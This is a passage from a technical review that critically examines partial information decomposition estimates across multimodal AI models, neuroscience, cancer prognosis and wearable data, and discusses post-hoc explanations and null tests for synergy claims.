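It is less certain whether this reveals a bottleneck in the models. Accuracy on these questions fell by only 1.6 to 4 points without audio, which could mean that the models fail to use the sound or that many of the questions can be answered by sight. Decomposing the models' outputs cannot distinguish between these explanations, but decomposing the correct answers could, by showing how much synergy was available to use.

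The atoms are also a poor guide to how much audio improves accuracy. Removing the audio removes its unique information and the synergy. For VITA-1.5, these total 0.79 bits on the sound questions and 0.82 bits on the questions meant to need both modalities, but accuracy falls by 26.2 points on the sound questions and 1.6 points on the others. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the same pattern. Perhaps audio often changes the answers to the second group of questions without making them more accurate, and an output decomposition would count those changes in full.

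The estimates also show signs of error. Fang and colleagues' published prompts offer either two or four choices, so an answer can carry at most 2 bits. Yet on the questions meant to need both modalities, the atoms add up to 2.39 bits for the larger Qwen model and 2.17 for VITA-1.5. The formula is also not fully conditional on the text. It compares every prediction with one average over the whole dataset instead of an average for the question asked, so the estimates still include whatever the question alone reveals about the answer. The gap between vision and synergy is large enough that correcting these errors probably wouldn't reverse their order, but the exact values deserve little confidence.

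### Reweighting training examples

If the atoms identify how a model uses its inputs, they might also help improve the model. Fang and colleagues tested this on vision-language models by calculating how much each of 3,000 MMBench training examples contributed to each atom.

They looked for examples where using both inputs made the model much more certain than either input alone, but where synergy and text-unique information had small shares. They tripled the weight of 389 such examples to help the model learn to combine its inputs better. They halved the weight of the 746 examples with the largest text-unique shares to discourage likely language shortcuts. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

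Three control conditions raised and lowered the same numbers of weights but chose the examples at random, by difficulty, or by how much adding the image reduced the model's uncertainty. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures for the fine-tuned versions are averages over three runs, or nine for random weighting.

| Training | MMBench | MMStar | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.3 | 60.7 | 86.4 | 54.1 |
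| Equal weights | 89.1 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 54.0 |
| Random | 88.8 | 61.5 | 86.9 | 54.1 |
| Difficulty | 89.4 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 54.3 |
| Effect of the image | 89.6 | 63.0 | 87.8 | 53.8 |
| PID | 90.2 | 64.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 |

On MMStar, PID weighting beat equal weighting by 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.2). Synergy on held-out MMStar questions rose from 1.20 to 1.36 bits. Scores fell by 0.5 points on MMMU and 0.3 points on PMC-VQA, which both depend more on knowledge.

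The comparison with the last control is the most informative about the atoms. When the model can only guess from the image alone, the gain in certainty that Fang and colleagues look for is almost the same as the reduction in uncertainty that this control uses, so the two methods differ mainly in the use of the atoms. Using the atoms added 1.3 points on MMStar, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.4, so the advantage is probably real but could be very small.

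It is less clear why the weighting worked. The calculation scores each example by keeping its image fixed and averaging over the texts in a batch. If the image alone is uninformative, every example gets the same text-unique contribution, regardless of how informative its own text is. Other parts of the score, such as the model's confidence when given both inputs, would then determine which examples are labelled as shortcuts. Fang and colleagues report that fixing the text instead produced similar synergy scores, with a correlation of 0.87, but this check does not cover the text-unique scores.

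The method also failed on one of the three models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved from 60.0 to 61.5 on MMStar, but Gemma3-12B fell from 56.2 to 54.3 on MMStar and from 59.3 to 54.1 on MMMU. Gemma3 had little synergy to begin with, and Fang and colleagues suggest that reweighting can strengthen an existing tendency to combine inputs but may not create one. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment included only one such model. The results support the claim that scores derived from PID can help to choose training examples for some models. As with choosing a model architecture, the scores can be useful even if the atoms are not accurate in bits.

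### The direction of fusion

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) reduces the decomposition to one percentage. The method clusters a model's text, image and output embeddings, solves the BROJA problem with a faster algorithm, and defines the image's contribution as its share of the unique information, U_image / (U_image + U_text), which excludes redundancy and synergy.

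They used it to compare ways of joining the modalities. In cross-attention, one modality guides how the model processes the other.

| Fusion method | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Image guides text | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Text guides image | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| Joined without interaction | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Each guides the other | 54.7% | 45.3% |

The guiding modality gets the larger share in both one-way designs. Amit and colleagues recommend symmetric fusion when both inputs should count equally, and warn that letting text guide the image may favour text. The table supports the warning better than the recommendation, because letting the image guide the text gives almost the same balance as letting each guide the other.

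A more basic problem is that the score is undefined when two inputs have identical relations to the output. Neither input then has any unique information under BROJA, so the exact score is zero divided by zero. Amit and colleagues validated the score on such a case. They generated two independent inputs with the same normal distribution, set the output to their sum or their product, and reported contributions of about 50 percent each, as expected. Those results must come from small errors that happen to be about equal. If the output is a weighted sum with even slightly unequal weights, the exact score is 100 to 0.

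Amit and colleagues' tests with damaged inputs also give reason for doubt. Adding noise to the images raised the image's share from 42.6 to 44.9 percent, although a less informative image should contribute less. They suggest that the model adapts to the altered input. In their table, dummy text lowered the text's share from 57.4 to 52.3 percent, although they write that it increased the model's reliance on text. Scrambling the word order raised the text's share to 61.2 percent.

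For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score attributes between 41 and 48 percent of the unique information to the image on five kinds of task, whereas Xiu and colleagues found very little vision-unique information in LLaVA-1.5. The two studies use different tasks and decompose different variables. One decomposes clusters of output embeddings, and the other decomposes the choice of a letter after masking the question. The image's unique contribution to a model therefore depends on both the task and the variables chosen.

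### Attention heads and hallucination

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, apply a similar idea inside the network as it generates free text. They examine attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that draw information from different parts of the input. They compare each head's normal output with its output when noise replaces the image, the text or both. The less the output changes when noise replaces one modality, the more they attribute to the other.

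Qin and colleagues classify heads that draw mostly on one modality as visual or language heads, and those with a more even mixture as "synergy heads". The last name is misleading because the classification depends on the balance between the visual and language scores, which can be even without any synergy in the PID sense. They acknowledge that their separate synergy score approximates S − R at best and measures similarity between vectors, not information in bits.

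Their main finding concerns hallucinations, where a model describes something that is not in the picture. They examined about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 50 image captions. In synergy heads, the visual and language scores averaged 0.43 and 0.54 for correct tokens, but 0.28 and 0.62 for hallucinated ones. The number and strength of purely visual or purely language heads were not strongly related to hallucination.

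Qin and colleagues also provide the most direct check of noise masking by repeating the analysis with zeros, a different kind of noise, and embeddings from another image or text. Between 92 and 95 percent of the head labels stayed the same, and the visual score was lower for hallucinated tokens every time. This is reassuring for their categories, though a label can stay the same while the underlying number changes considerably. Xiu and colleagues or Fang and colleagues could run the same test on their atoms by replacing the noise with images or texts from other questions.

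The researchers then rescaled the visual and language inputs to each synergy head during text generation so that the visual share matched a chosen target. With a target of 50 percent, the proportion of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0 to 36.9 percent. With a target of 40 percent, the proportion for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 27.2 to 23.3 percent.

They interpret this as evidence that a drift towards language causes hallucinations, and say that lowering the visual share can induce them. Their results for different targets do not fit that account well. A target of 30 percent is about the visual share they measured for hallucinated tokens, so it should increase hallucinations. Instead, hallucinations fell to 39.0 percent for LLaVA and 23.8 percent for Qwen, most of the improvement achieved with the best targets. The evidence that lowering the visual share induces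 hallucinations consists of example replies and small drops on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 72.5 to 72.1 for LLaVA and from 76.8 to 75.6 for Qwen. The intervention clearly reduces hallucinations, but most of the benefit seems to come from something other than restoring the visual share, such as keeping the balance constant from one token to the next. Applying the same rescaling to randomly chosen heads would show whether the synergy heads matter.

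## Attributing predictive gains in neuroscience and medicine

Neuroscientists also use PID to compare two competing models of the same brain activity. The sources are the models' predictions, and the target is the activity itself. This avoids most of the difficulty of estimating atoms from complex inputs, because each source is a single number at each moment, however many features its model uses.

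### Phonemes or acoustic edges

When people listen to speech, some of their brain activity follows the sound. Researchers study this by predicting the activity from features of the recording, such as a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency over time. Earlier studies found that adding articulatory features improved the predictions. These features describe how a speaker produces each phoneme (a basic sound unit of a language), including, for example, the position of the tongue. The researchers interpreted the gain as a sign that the brain converts sound into categories specific to speech.

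In *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, Daube, Ince and Gross (2019) tested whether simpler features could explain the gain. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, on 24 people listening to a 55-minute story. Their benchmark model combined a 31-channel spectrogram with 23 articulatory features. The main alternative kept the spectrogram but replaced the articulatory features with a measure of how fast the energy in each channel was rising, which marks acoustic edges such as syllable onsets. Both models were linear, and they tuned each one separately and tested it on parts of the story not used to train it.

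Adding articulatory features to the spectrogram raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 0.0093, which reproduced the earlier finding. Marking only when each phoneme began raised the correlation by 0.0081, so most of the gain came from timing. The acoustic-edge model beat the benchmark by 0.0073, and adding articulatory features to that model raised the correlation by only another 0.0013.

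Two models can do well on different stretches of the story, so the acoustic model could score better than the benchmark without predicting the same activity. Daube and colleagues therefore decomposed the information that the two models' held-out predictions carried about the recorded activity. They divided every atom by the information in the benchmark's prediction, so a redundancy of 1 would mean that the acoustic model captured all of that information. They repeated the analysis on public electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity, including some of the data behind the original finding.

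| Recordings | Redundancy | Unique to the articulatory benchmark | Unique to the acoustic-edge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, 24 people | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| EEG, 13 people | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The intervals for the benchmark's unique information include zero in both rows. Synergy was no higher than after shifting the benchmark's predictions in time, which destroys their relation to the recording. The acoustic model therefore predicted essentially everything the benchmark did, and a little more. The original gain was real, but it was no longer good evidence that the recordings reflected phoneme categories.

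Some redundancy is expected because both models contain the same spectrogram. In the EEG data, the spectrogram alone had a redundancy of 0.87 with the benchmark, and the overall loudness of the speech had 0.67. The benchmark had little unique information left, which is a more informative result than the redundancy.

That result also depends on the definition. Daube and colleagues used Ince's pointwise measure and calculated the atoms as if the variables were jointly Gaussian. In that setting, BROJA and MMI coincide, and both would give the benchmark zero unique information because it was the weaker model, even if it predicted different moments. Ince's measure can detect such a difference because it compares the models moment by moment. The main conclusion still holds under any of these definitions, because the benchmark's unique information and the synergy were both close to zero, and their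 sum is the conditional mutual information, which doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined.

Daube and colleagues used PID again to examine another apparent sign of phoneme processing. Researchers can decode from brain activity whether a listener has just heard a vowel, nasal, plosive or fricative. The target was the phoneme class, and the sources were the recorded activity and the activity predicted by one of the models. Even the predictions of the model that received only overall loudness contained all the useful information about phoneme class that the recording did. The recording's unique information was negative, meaning that it sometimes pointed to the wrong class when the prediction did not. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the brain has categorised the phonemes, since activity that merely follows loudness would also allow it.

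The performance scores already suggested most of the first conclusion, because adding articulatory features to the acoustic model barely improved performance. PID contributed more to the second, because comparing how well phonemes can be decoded from two signals would not show whether the signals contain the same information about the phonemes.

Neither analysis rules out that articulatory features explain some of the response. Daube and colleagues acknowledge that another analysis might isolate a part of the response, probably a small one, where those features do better. The atoms also describe only what linear models extracted from the features. Daube and colleagues repeated the modelling at the brain locations that best suited the benchmark before calculating the atoms, to make the comparison a hard test of their own explanation.

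### Sight and touch

The speech study used redundancy to reject an explanation, whereas the main finding of *Neural Encoding of Active Multi-Sensing Enhances Perceptual Decision-Making* (Delis, Ince and colleagues, 2022) was synergy. Participants moved a finger over a device that simulated two ridged surfaces and judged which had the higher ridges. They could feel the ridges on some trials, saw matching stripes on a screen on others, and had both on the rest. The screen showed only the part of the surface under the finger, so participants had to explore in every condition. They decided where to move and when to answer.

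Delis and colleagues recorded EEG and measured how closely it tracked the speed and direction of the finger. They analysed data from 12 of the 14 participants. When both senses were available, the EEG tracked the movements more closely, and participants decided faster and more accurately.

These results show that having both senses helped, but not how the brain's responses to sight and touch were related. The decomposition used the neural representations of exploration by sight and by touch as sources, and the representation of exploration with both senses as the target. Delis and colleagues found synergy over sensory and motor areas on the opposite side of the brain from the exploring hand, and this synergy predicted how well participants performed with both senses.

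The decomposition therefore identified a location in the brain, which accuracy and reaction times could not have done, and suggested a possible mechanism for the benefit. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because the target was a neural representation rather than the correct answer, and the link with performance is a correlation in a small group. Synergy also doesn't require the brain to process the senses in a special combined way, since two signals whose effects add can be synergistic, as in the Gaussian example in the section on definitions.

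### Cancer survival

Medical researchers often want to know whether an extra test makes a prognosis more accurate. Liang and colleagues applied CVX, their clustering estimator, to data from two groups of cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The two modalities were pathology (microscope images of tissue) and genomics (mutations, gene copy numbers and gene activity). The target was survival time, divided into four ranges.

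They compared the atoms with concordance scores that an earlier study had reported for survival models. These scores measure how often a model correctly ranks two patients by risk, with 0.5 expected by chance.

| | Lower-grade glioma (479 patients) | Pancreatic cancer (209 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 |
| Unique to pathology | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Unique to genomics | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Synergy | 0.02 | 0.15 |
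| Concordance, pathology alone | 0.668 | 0.580 |
| Concordance, genomics alone | 0.792 | 0.593 |
| Concordance, both | 0.808 | 0.653 |

Liang and colleagues concluded that only genomics carried relevant information in glioma, a type of brain tumour, and that combining genomics with pathology would help only in pancreatic cancer. Consistent with this, adding pathology to genomics improved concordance by 0.016 in glioma and 0.060 in pancreatic cancer.

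Some of these values are small enough to be estimation error. Liang and colleagues grouped each modality into three clusters, so the table of counts had 36 cells. If the inputs and labels were unrelated, the bias formula from the section on estimation would give about 0.02 to 0.03 bits of spurious synergy for 479 patients and 0.04 to 0.06 bits for 209. The glioma synergy of 0.02 bits is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The 0.06 bits from genomics are well above the 0.01 bits of spurious information expected for a single modality.

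In pancreatic cancer, bias could account for roughly a third of the synergy. Without it, the synergy would be about 0.1 bits, still more than the unique information in genomics, which would fall to about 0.06 bits. But Liang and colleagues report no intervals, so it isn't clear whether this order would hold in another sample of patients. They could have corrected the bias, since both groups exceed the 144 patients needed for a table of this size under the rule from Lorenz and colleagues.

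The estimates have two other possible sources of error. The clusters came from the features of neural networks trained to predict survival, and Liang and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated the atoms on patients outside the training set. If they did not, overfitting could have increased the estimates. They also do not explain how they applied the four ranges to patients who were still alive when follow-up ended, whose survival times are unknown.

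The concordance scores are a stronger reason for doubt. The atoms add up to 0.10 bits in glioma and 0.29 in pancreatic cancer, yet models predicted survival much better in glioma. Pathology alone had a higher concordance in glioma than both modalities together had in pancreatic cancer, although its atoms imply only 0.02 bits. Concordance and bits measure different things, so they can disagree somewhat, but a reversal this large suggests that the clusters lost much of the information about glioma or that the pancreatic estimates are too high.

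The finding of no redundancy is also doubtful. The earlier study had suggested that combining modalities brings little benefit in some cancers because the modalities overlap. Liang and colleagues rejected this explanation on the basis of their atoms. But in glioma, pathology predicts survival fairly well alone and adds little to genomics, as would be expected if the two overlapped. The atoms agree with the performance table about when to combine the modalities, but the table had already shown this, and its scores contradict the new claim about why.

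### Mood and smartphone data

Liang and colleagues also predicted the daily mood of 17 adolescents, some at high risk of suicide, from what they typed on their phones and the timing of their keystrokes. CVX estimated 0.40 bits of synergy, 0.12 of redundancy and 0.04 of information unique to the keystroke timing. The purely synergistic dataset was the most similar of their ten synthetic datasets, so they recommended the three models that had performed best on it.

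Those models were the best three of the ten, with one tied for third. The most accurate reached 57 percent, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common mood. Three models chosen at random would rarely do so well. But the same three had also ranked in the top three, counting ties, on the planted datasets with purely redundant or purely unique information. The recommendation could have been the same whichever atom was largest, so its success does not confirm that the mood data were synergistic.

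The estimate may also partly reflect differences between people. Each adolescent contributed many days of data, and typing habits can identify a person. Some of the information about mood may therefore come from identifying who was typing, which would do little to help detect a change in one person's mood.

### A wider biomedical evaluation

These case studies covered few diseases, and the researchers who developed the estimators also chose the examples. *Evaluating an information theoretic approach for selecting multimodal data fusion methods* (Ding, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested the atoms on seven pairs of modalities from four groups of patients. The data included clinical records, radiology, pathology and genomics, and the tasks were to predict survival or recurrence in non-small-cell lung cancer, prostate cancer and glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

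Consistency between the atoms and the models' performance was 0 percent for three of the seven pairs, between 66 and 89 percent for three others, and 100 percent for one. Ding and colleagues conclude that the atoms are informative but not yet accurate enough to be a reliable guide to combining medical data. Liang and colleagues reported a much more favourable result for choosing models, but their percentages were shares of the best model's accuracy, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

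Ding and colleagues propose two improvements to the calculation: a way to determine the best parameters and estimates of uncertainty. The parameters matter because, in the pancreatic data, using five clusters per modality instead of three would raise the expected spurious synergy from about 0.05 bits to at least 0.17, more than the entire reported value. A researcher could therefore make synergy the largest atom by choosing more clusters.

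Uncertainty estimates from resampled patients would show whether the order of the atoms is stable, but they would not remove this bias, because every resample has the same sparse cells as the original data. The procedure in *Interpreting higher-order dependence in multimorbidity using cohort data*, a study of people with several long-term conditions, addresses more of the problem. It screens combinations of variables with permutation tests that limit false discoveries, corrects the atoms for small samples, and checks whether the results depend on the definition of redundancy.

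### Planted synergy in wearable data

Simulation can test whether a model exploits synergy that is known to exist. *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) uses PID as part of the rationale for a small model that combines data from wearable devices. The model is proposed as a way to screen for cognitive decline from heart-rate variability, brain activity, movement and speech. It adds the outputs of a linear branch and an attention branch, and the attention branch lets each modality's contribution depend on the others.

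In the first simulations, every feature was a linear function of one hidden severity score, plus noise. Combining the modalities should then mainly average out the noise, and a linear model should do nearly as well as any other. BioSync reached an AUC of 0.929, and logistic regression, a linear model, reached 0.925. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance.

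Another simulation made the diagnosis depend on whether a hidden heart value and a hidden brain value had the same sign. Like XOR, this is pure synergy between the two, which makes it a cleaner test than the planted datasets of Liang and colleagues. In a sample of 360 simulated people, logistic regression scored 0.534 from the heart features alone and 0.514 from the brain features alone. Movement and speech also carried weak signals, so logistic regression could still do well with all four modalities.

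| Model | AUC, 360 people | AUC, 1,440 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| BioSync | 0.913 | 0.939 |
| Attention branch alone | 0.910 | 0.951 |

BioSync recovered information that logistic regression could not use, and its advantage grew with sample size. But attention was not the best way to recover that information. In a separate comparison on the same kind of data, a tuned neural network without attention reached 0.953 with 360 people and 0.975 with 1,440, compared with 0.904 and 0.935 for BioSync. A support vector machine, an older nonlinear method, also outperformed BioSync at both sizes. Knowing that the data were synergistic was enough to rule out a purely linear model, but not to choose among nonlinear models.

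Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also tested whether attention weights could be used for attribution. The weights stayed nearly equal across modalities, and their rank correlation with the drop in performance after removing each modality ranged from −0.32 to 0.32, so they cannot replace measuring that drop.

Real recordings gave less evidence that synergy was useful. BioSync matched logistic regression on one dataset of wearable recordings. Refined versions outperformed logistic regression on smartwatch data from 469 people in a Parkinson's study, although a tuned neural network did almost as well. Better performance from a nonlinear model doesn't establish synergy between modalities, because the useful nonlinear pattern may lie within a single modality. The simulation shows that BioSync can use such synergy, but it doesn't show whether real patients' heart and brain signals contain it.

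### Decisions that depend on the atoms

A hospital deciding whether to sequence a tumour after examining it under a microscope needs to know how much sequencing improves its prediction of the patient's outcome. It can measure that improvement directly, in whatever score it cares about, by comparing two well-trained models, one using microscopy alone and one using both microscopy and sequencing. This comparison does not require separating unique information from synergy, so a decomposition changes the decision only if the comparison is missing or unreliable.

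Partial information decomposition matters more when researchers are testing an explanation for a predictive gain. Daube and colleagues needed to measure redundancy to learn whether two models captured the same information. Their answer changed what researchers could infer from a published gain. It was also convincing because the unique information could easily have been large, which would have left the phoneme explanation viable. In the pancreatic data, by contrast, the concordance scores had already shown that combining the modalities helped, and either high unique information or high synergy would have been consistent with those scores.

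The split could still affect the design of a pancreatic cancer model, because high synergy is often used to argue for a model that lets the modalities interact. Researchers can test that argument by comparing such a model with one that only adds separate risk scores from pathology and genomics. If the simpler model ranks new patients equally well, the 0.15 bits of synergy are no reason to use the more complex one, even if the estimate is correct.

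## Explanations written after the result, and how to test them

In the pancreatic cancer data, a researcher could have explained high synergy or high unique information equally well. If someone writes an explanation after seeing a result, and would have changed it to fit a different result, the explanation is a post-hoc narrative. It may be true, but the result is not evidence for it, because no result could have counted against it.

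In a well-known example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found locations in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on how neural networks produce their answers. One involves saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that the maps could still look plausible. Later, researchers extracted apparently meaningful features from untrained language models. Exhaustive searches of small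 networks have also found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

The paper includes a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with randomised weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on some information about its input words. It is therefore more useful to compare a trained network with a random one, since beating chance doesn't show that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

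*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies four causes of such failures, and all of them can affect PID. Estimation error produces spurious synergy in small samples. A method can also assume the wrong kind of model, as Flow-PID does when it applies Gaussian formulas to XOR. A researcher can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for instance by citing a model's output atoms as evidence about its accuracy. The paper considers the deepest problem to be non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. PID has this problem because three mutual informations can't determine four atoms, however much data a researcher collects.

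### A story for every pattern

Running a decomposition requires choosing a definition of redundancy, a number of clusters, a way to mask missing inputs and a target. Three options for each would give 81 possible analyses. These choices affect the results, as the two-bit copy and the pancreatic clusters showed, so an analyst who makes them after seeing the atoms can often find an analysis that supports the explanation they prefer.

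Even an analyst who runs only one version can explain whatever comes out. For sarcasm in video clips, each atom has a ready explanation:

| Largest atom | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Speakers signal sarcasm in both words and manner so that nobody misses it |
| Unique to text | Exaggerated praise gives sarcasm away on the page |
| Unique to video | A deadpan face gives it away whatever the words are |
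| Synergy | Sarcasm is a clash between the words and the delivery |

This has happened in published results on MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos. Ma and Yu decomposed the information that video and text carry about sentiment. They found a synergy of 0.69 and no more than 0.03 of unique information in either input, and explained that facial cues help to clarify the words. For the same pair of inputs, Liang and colleagues found no synergy and 0.70 bits of unique information in one input, and described language as the dominant modality. Both analyses could be correct, because Ma and Yu's method, PIDReg, decomposes features that it has trained to look Gaussian and uses a continuous sentiment score, whereas Liang and colleagues' method, BATCH, needs a label with a limited number of values. But each explanation sounds like a general fact about how people express opinions, even though only one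 of the two results would support it.

The explanation that language dominates also seems to rest on a mix-up. An input's unique information plus the redundancy gives the total that the input carries alone, which should be the same in every pair. In Liang and colleagues' detailed results, the totals agree to within 0.01 bits if the unique terms follow the order in which the paper names the inputs. Video then carries 1.00 bit in both of its pairs, text 0.30 and 0.31, and audio 0.26 in both. In the opposite order, text would carry 1.00 bit in one pair and 0.26 in another. The 0.70 bits reported beside this plausible explanation therefore almost certainly belong to video, not language.

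Ma and Yu's explanation for the redundancy between audio and text has a similar weakness. They attribute it to intonation, which tends to follow the emotional meaning of the words. On MOSI, a smaller sentiment dataset, audio and text have a redundancy of 9.15, but so do audio and video, where that explanation doesn't apply. On MOSEI, audio and text have more synergy (0.30) than redundancy (0.19).

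### Sarcasm in MUStARD

For MUStARD, BATCH estimated 0.30 bits of synergy and 0.01 bits of information unique to text. The rescaled human ratings gave 0.16 and 0.17, respectively. Liang and colleagues wrote that high synergy matches intuition, because sarcasm often involves a contradiction between what somebody says and how they say it. They attributed the difference from the ratings to subjectivity, since raters may disagree about whether the sarcasm is in the words alone or in the words and video together. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but together they leave no result that would count against the estimate, because they treat a match with intuition as support and attribute a mismatch with human ratings to the raters.

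The raters did disagree. On MUStARD, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.08 for text-unique information and −0.04 for synergy, both slightly worse than chance. Raters found clips easier to judge when they contained the quality in question, such as humour or sarcasm. Agreement about synergy was 0.13 for those clips and −0.10 for the rest. The low agreement is good evidence that the ratings are unreliable and so can't confirm the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

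The published comparison also makes the gap look smaller than it is. The raters judged video and text, but 0.30 is BATCH's average synergy across three pairs of inputs: 0.37 for audio and text, 0.34 for video and text, and 0.20 for video and audio. For video and text alone, BATCH assigns 67 percent of the information to synergy and 2 percent to text. The raters' original scores, which Liang and colleagues report in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, correspond to 28 and 36 percent. Rescaling those scores to BATCH's total of 0.46 bits gives 0.13 bits of synergy instead of the published 0.16. Synergy would then rank third for the raters, just behind redundancy, instead of second as in the first paper.

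Two other human measurements, calculated from people's own predictions, also found more text-unique information than synergy. Text-unique information was 0.36 bits and synergy 0.32 when people judged each input separately, and 0.21 and 0.16 when the same person saw the second input after the first. These results are weak too. In the first version, agreement among people who saw the same material was between −0.21 and 0.17, and the target was people's own judgment, not the dataset's label. But correcting for the likely bias would strengthen the case for text. Three answers on a four-point scale have 64 possible combinations, so even 150 sets of answers could produce about 0.2 spurious bits, mostly synergy.

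The accuracy of published models gives another reason to doubt BATCH. Its atoms for audio and text add up to 0.53 bits. With that much information about a two-way label, an ideal classifier would be right at least 76 percent of the time, but the best of the eight published models reached 70 percent. If 70 percent is close to the best possible, the two inputs carry at most about 0.40 bits. The excess would all be in the synergy estimate, because only synergy depends on BATCH's two-input classifier, and the corrected estimate would be 0.24 bits or less instead of 0.37. Alternatively, all eight models may have missed patterns that a better one would find.

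Two experiments could settle most of this. The first repeats the estimate with a stronger text classifier, tested on unseen clips. BATCH counts information that a weak text classifier misses as synergy, so a rise in text-unique information and a fall in synergy would mean the original result was an artefact of training.

The other experiment would ask people to label several hundred clips from the transcript, the muted video, or both, and score their answers against the dataset's labels. BATCH implies that the transcript carries 0.15 bits. With that much information, no reader could correctly label more than about 72 percent of a balanced set. If readers did substantially better, the transcript would contain more information than BATCH found, and any amount beyond what the video carries would have to be unique to the text under any definition without negative atoms. If readers stayed below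 72 percent but improved greatly once they also saw the video, the result would support the synergy estimate.

### Three claims about synergy

Even a reliable estimate would support less than people often think. "Synergy explains why the model improved" combines three claims: that the data contain synergy, that the model uses it, and that using it caused the gain.

To show that the data contain synergy, a decomposition of the label must find more synergy than the same analysis finds in data without any. Showing that the model uses synergy requires examining its outputs, because a model can use synergy even when the data contain none. In Wenderoth and colleagues' experiment, interactions between inputs accounted for more than half of the behaviour of a network trained on random labels. A model can also fail to use synergy that the data do contain, as when an ensemble misses the synergy in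 XOR.

To show that synergy caused a gain, a researcher has to rule out the other terms in the log-loss identity, namely the new input's unique information and any difference in training quality. Comparing a model that can combine the inputs with an equally well-trained additive one, as suggested for the pancreatic data, would isolate the value of interaction. On MUStARD's audio and text, a model that averages separate predictions tied for the best result, while the models designed for synergy did worse. That counts against attributing the gain to detecting a clash between words and tone, at least in those models.

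Riedl and Rosas propose a five-rung ladder of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its effect causally, controlling it and predicting new results. Their best-developed example is a study of attention heads in language models by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. The researchers detected synergy between pairs of heads and located most of it in the middle layers of several model families. Randomly initialised networks did not show this pattern, so it passed the test that the saliency maps failed. Removing synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones, which is causal evidence. As evidence of control, training the synergistic parts of a model with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than training the redundant parts.

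Supervised fine-tuning showed no such advantage. Riedl and Rosas suggest that models may need reinforcement learning to make use of synergistic representations. This explanation, too, was written after the result, and testing it would mean predicting the same difference in a new model family before running the experiment.

Riedl and Rosas do make predictions of this kind for other questions. One concerns grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to solve new ones. They predict that O-information will change from positive (more redundancy) to negative (more synergy) during that jump. A smooth drift that follows training accuracy would falsify the prediction.

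The explanation of the MUStARD result has barely been tested. Nobody has reported what BATCH estimates for the same clips with shuffled labels. The closest thing to a test of a prediction used the atoms to choose a model, and this did slightly worse than choosing at random.

### Knowledge that an AI draws out of a person

A definition can also protect a claim from contrary evidence. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study in which people answered questions alone and with an AI. People did better with the AI even on questions it could not solve by itself. Because the AI alone provided almost no information about those answers, Riedl and Rosas attribute most of the improvement to synergy, especially on questions that people also found hard. A sceptic might object that the AI only reminded people of things they already knew. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy by definition, because the knowledge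 was absent from people's solo answers and appeared only through the interaction.

That answer depends on what the human source is. If it is everything the person knows, the information was in that source all along, and the AI merely helped the person to express it. If it is the person's solo answers, the knowledge is missing from the source, but that doesn't make it synergy. Suppose the AI's only contribution is to ask "Are you sure?" after every question. Its output never varies, and a constant adds no information to anything, so

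U_AI + S = I(AI;Y|human) = 0

Synergy is then zero, however many answers the person corrects. PID divides only the information that the chosen source variables hold, separately or together, so it doesn't count knowledge that enters the final answer from elsewhere.

The claim of synergy is falsifiable in a narrow sense, since people might not have improved on those questions. But if creating a new answer and remembering an old one both count as synergy, measuring synergy can't show which happened. A control group could show this if its members received a fixed prompt to think again instead of working with the AI. If the prompt helped as much as the AI did, the AI's replies would have contributed little beyond a reason to reconsider.

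As further evidence, Riedl and Rosas report that the benefit of the AI seemed to depend on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The estimated benefit for somebody with a score of zero was −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which is consistent with a considerable benefit. They also note that the study measured this ability without manipulating it.

### Null tests, planted signals and predictions

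Several tests can expose a false explanation, and each addresses a different way of being wrong.

| Test | Expected result | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Every atom is zero | Atoms created by small samples, sparse tables or overfitting |
| Shuffle one input within each label | BROJA's R, U1 and U2 stay the same | Synergy that has nothing to do with which inputs occur together |
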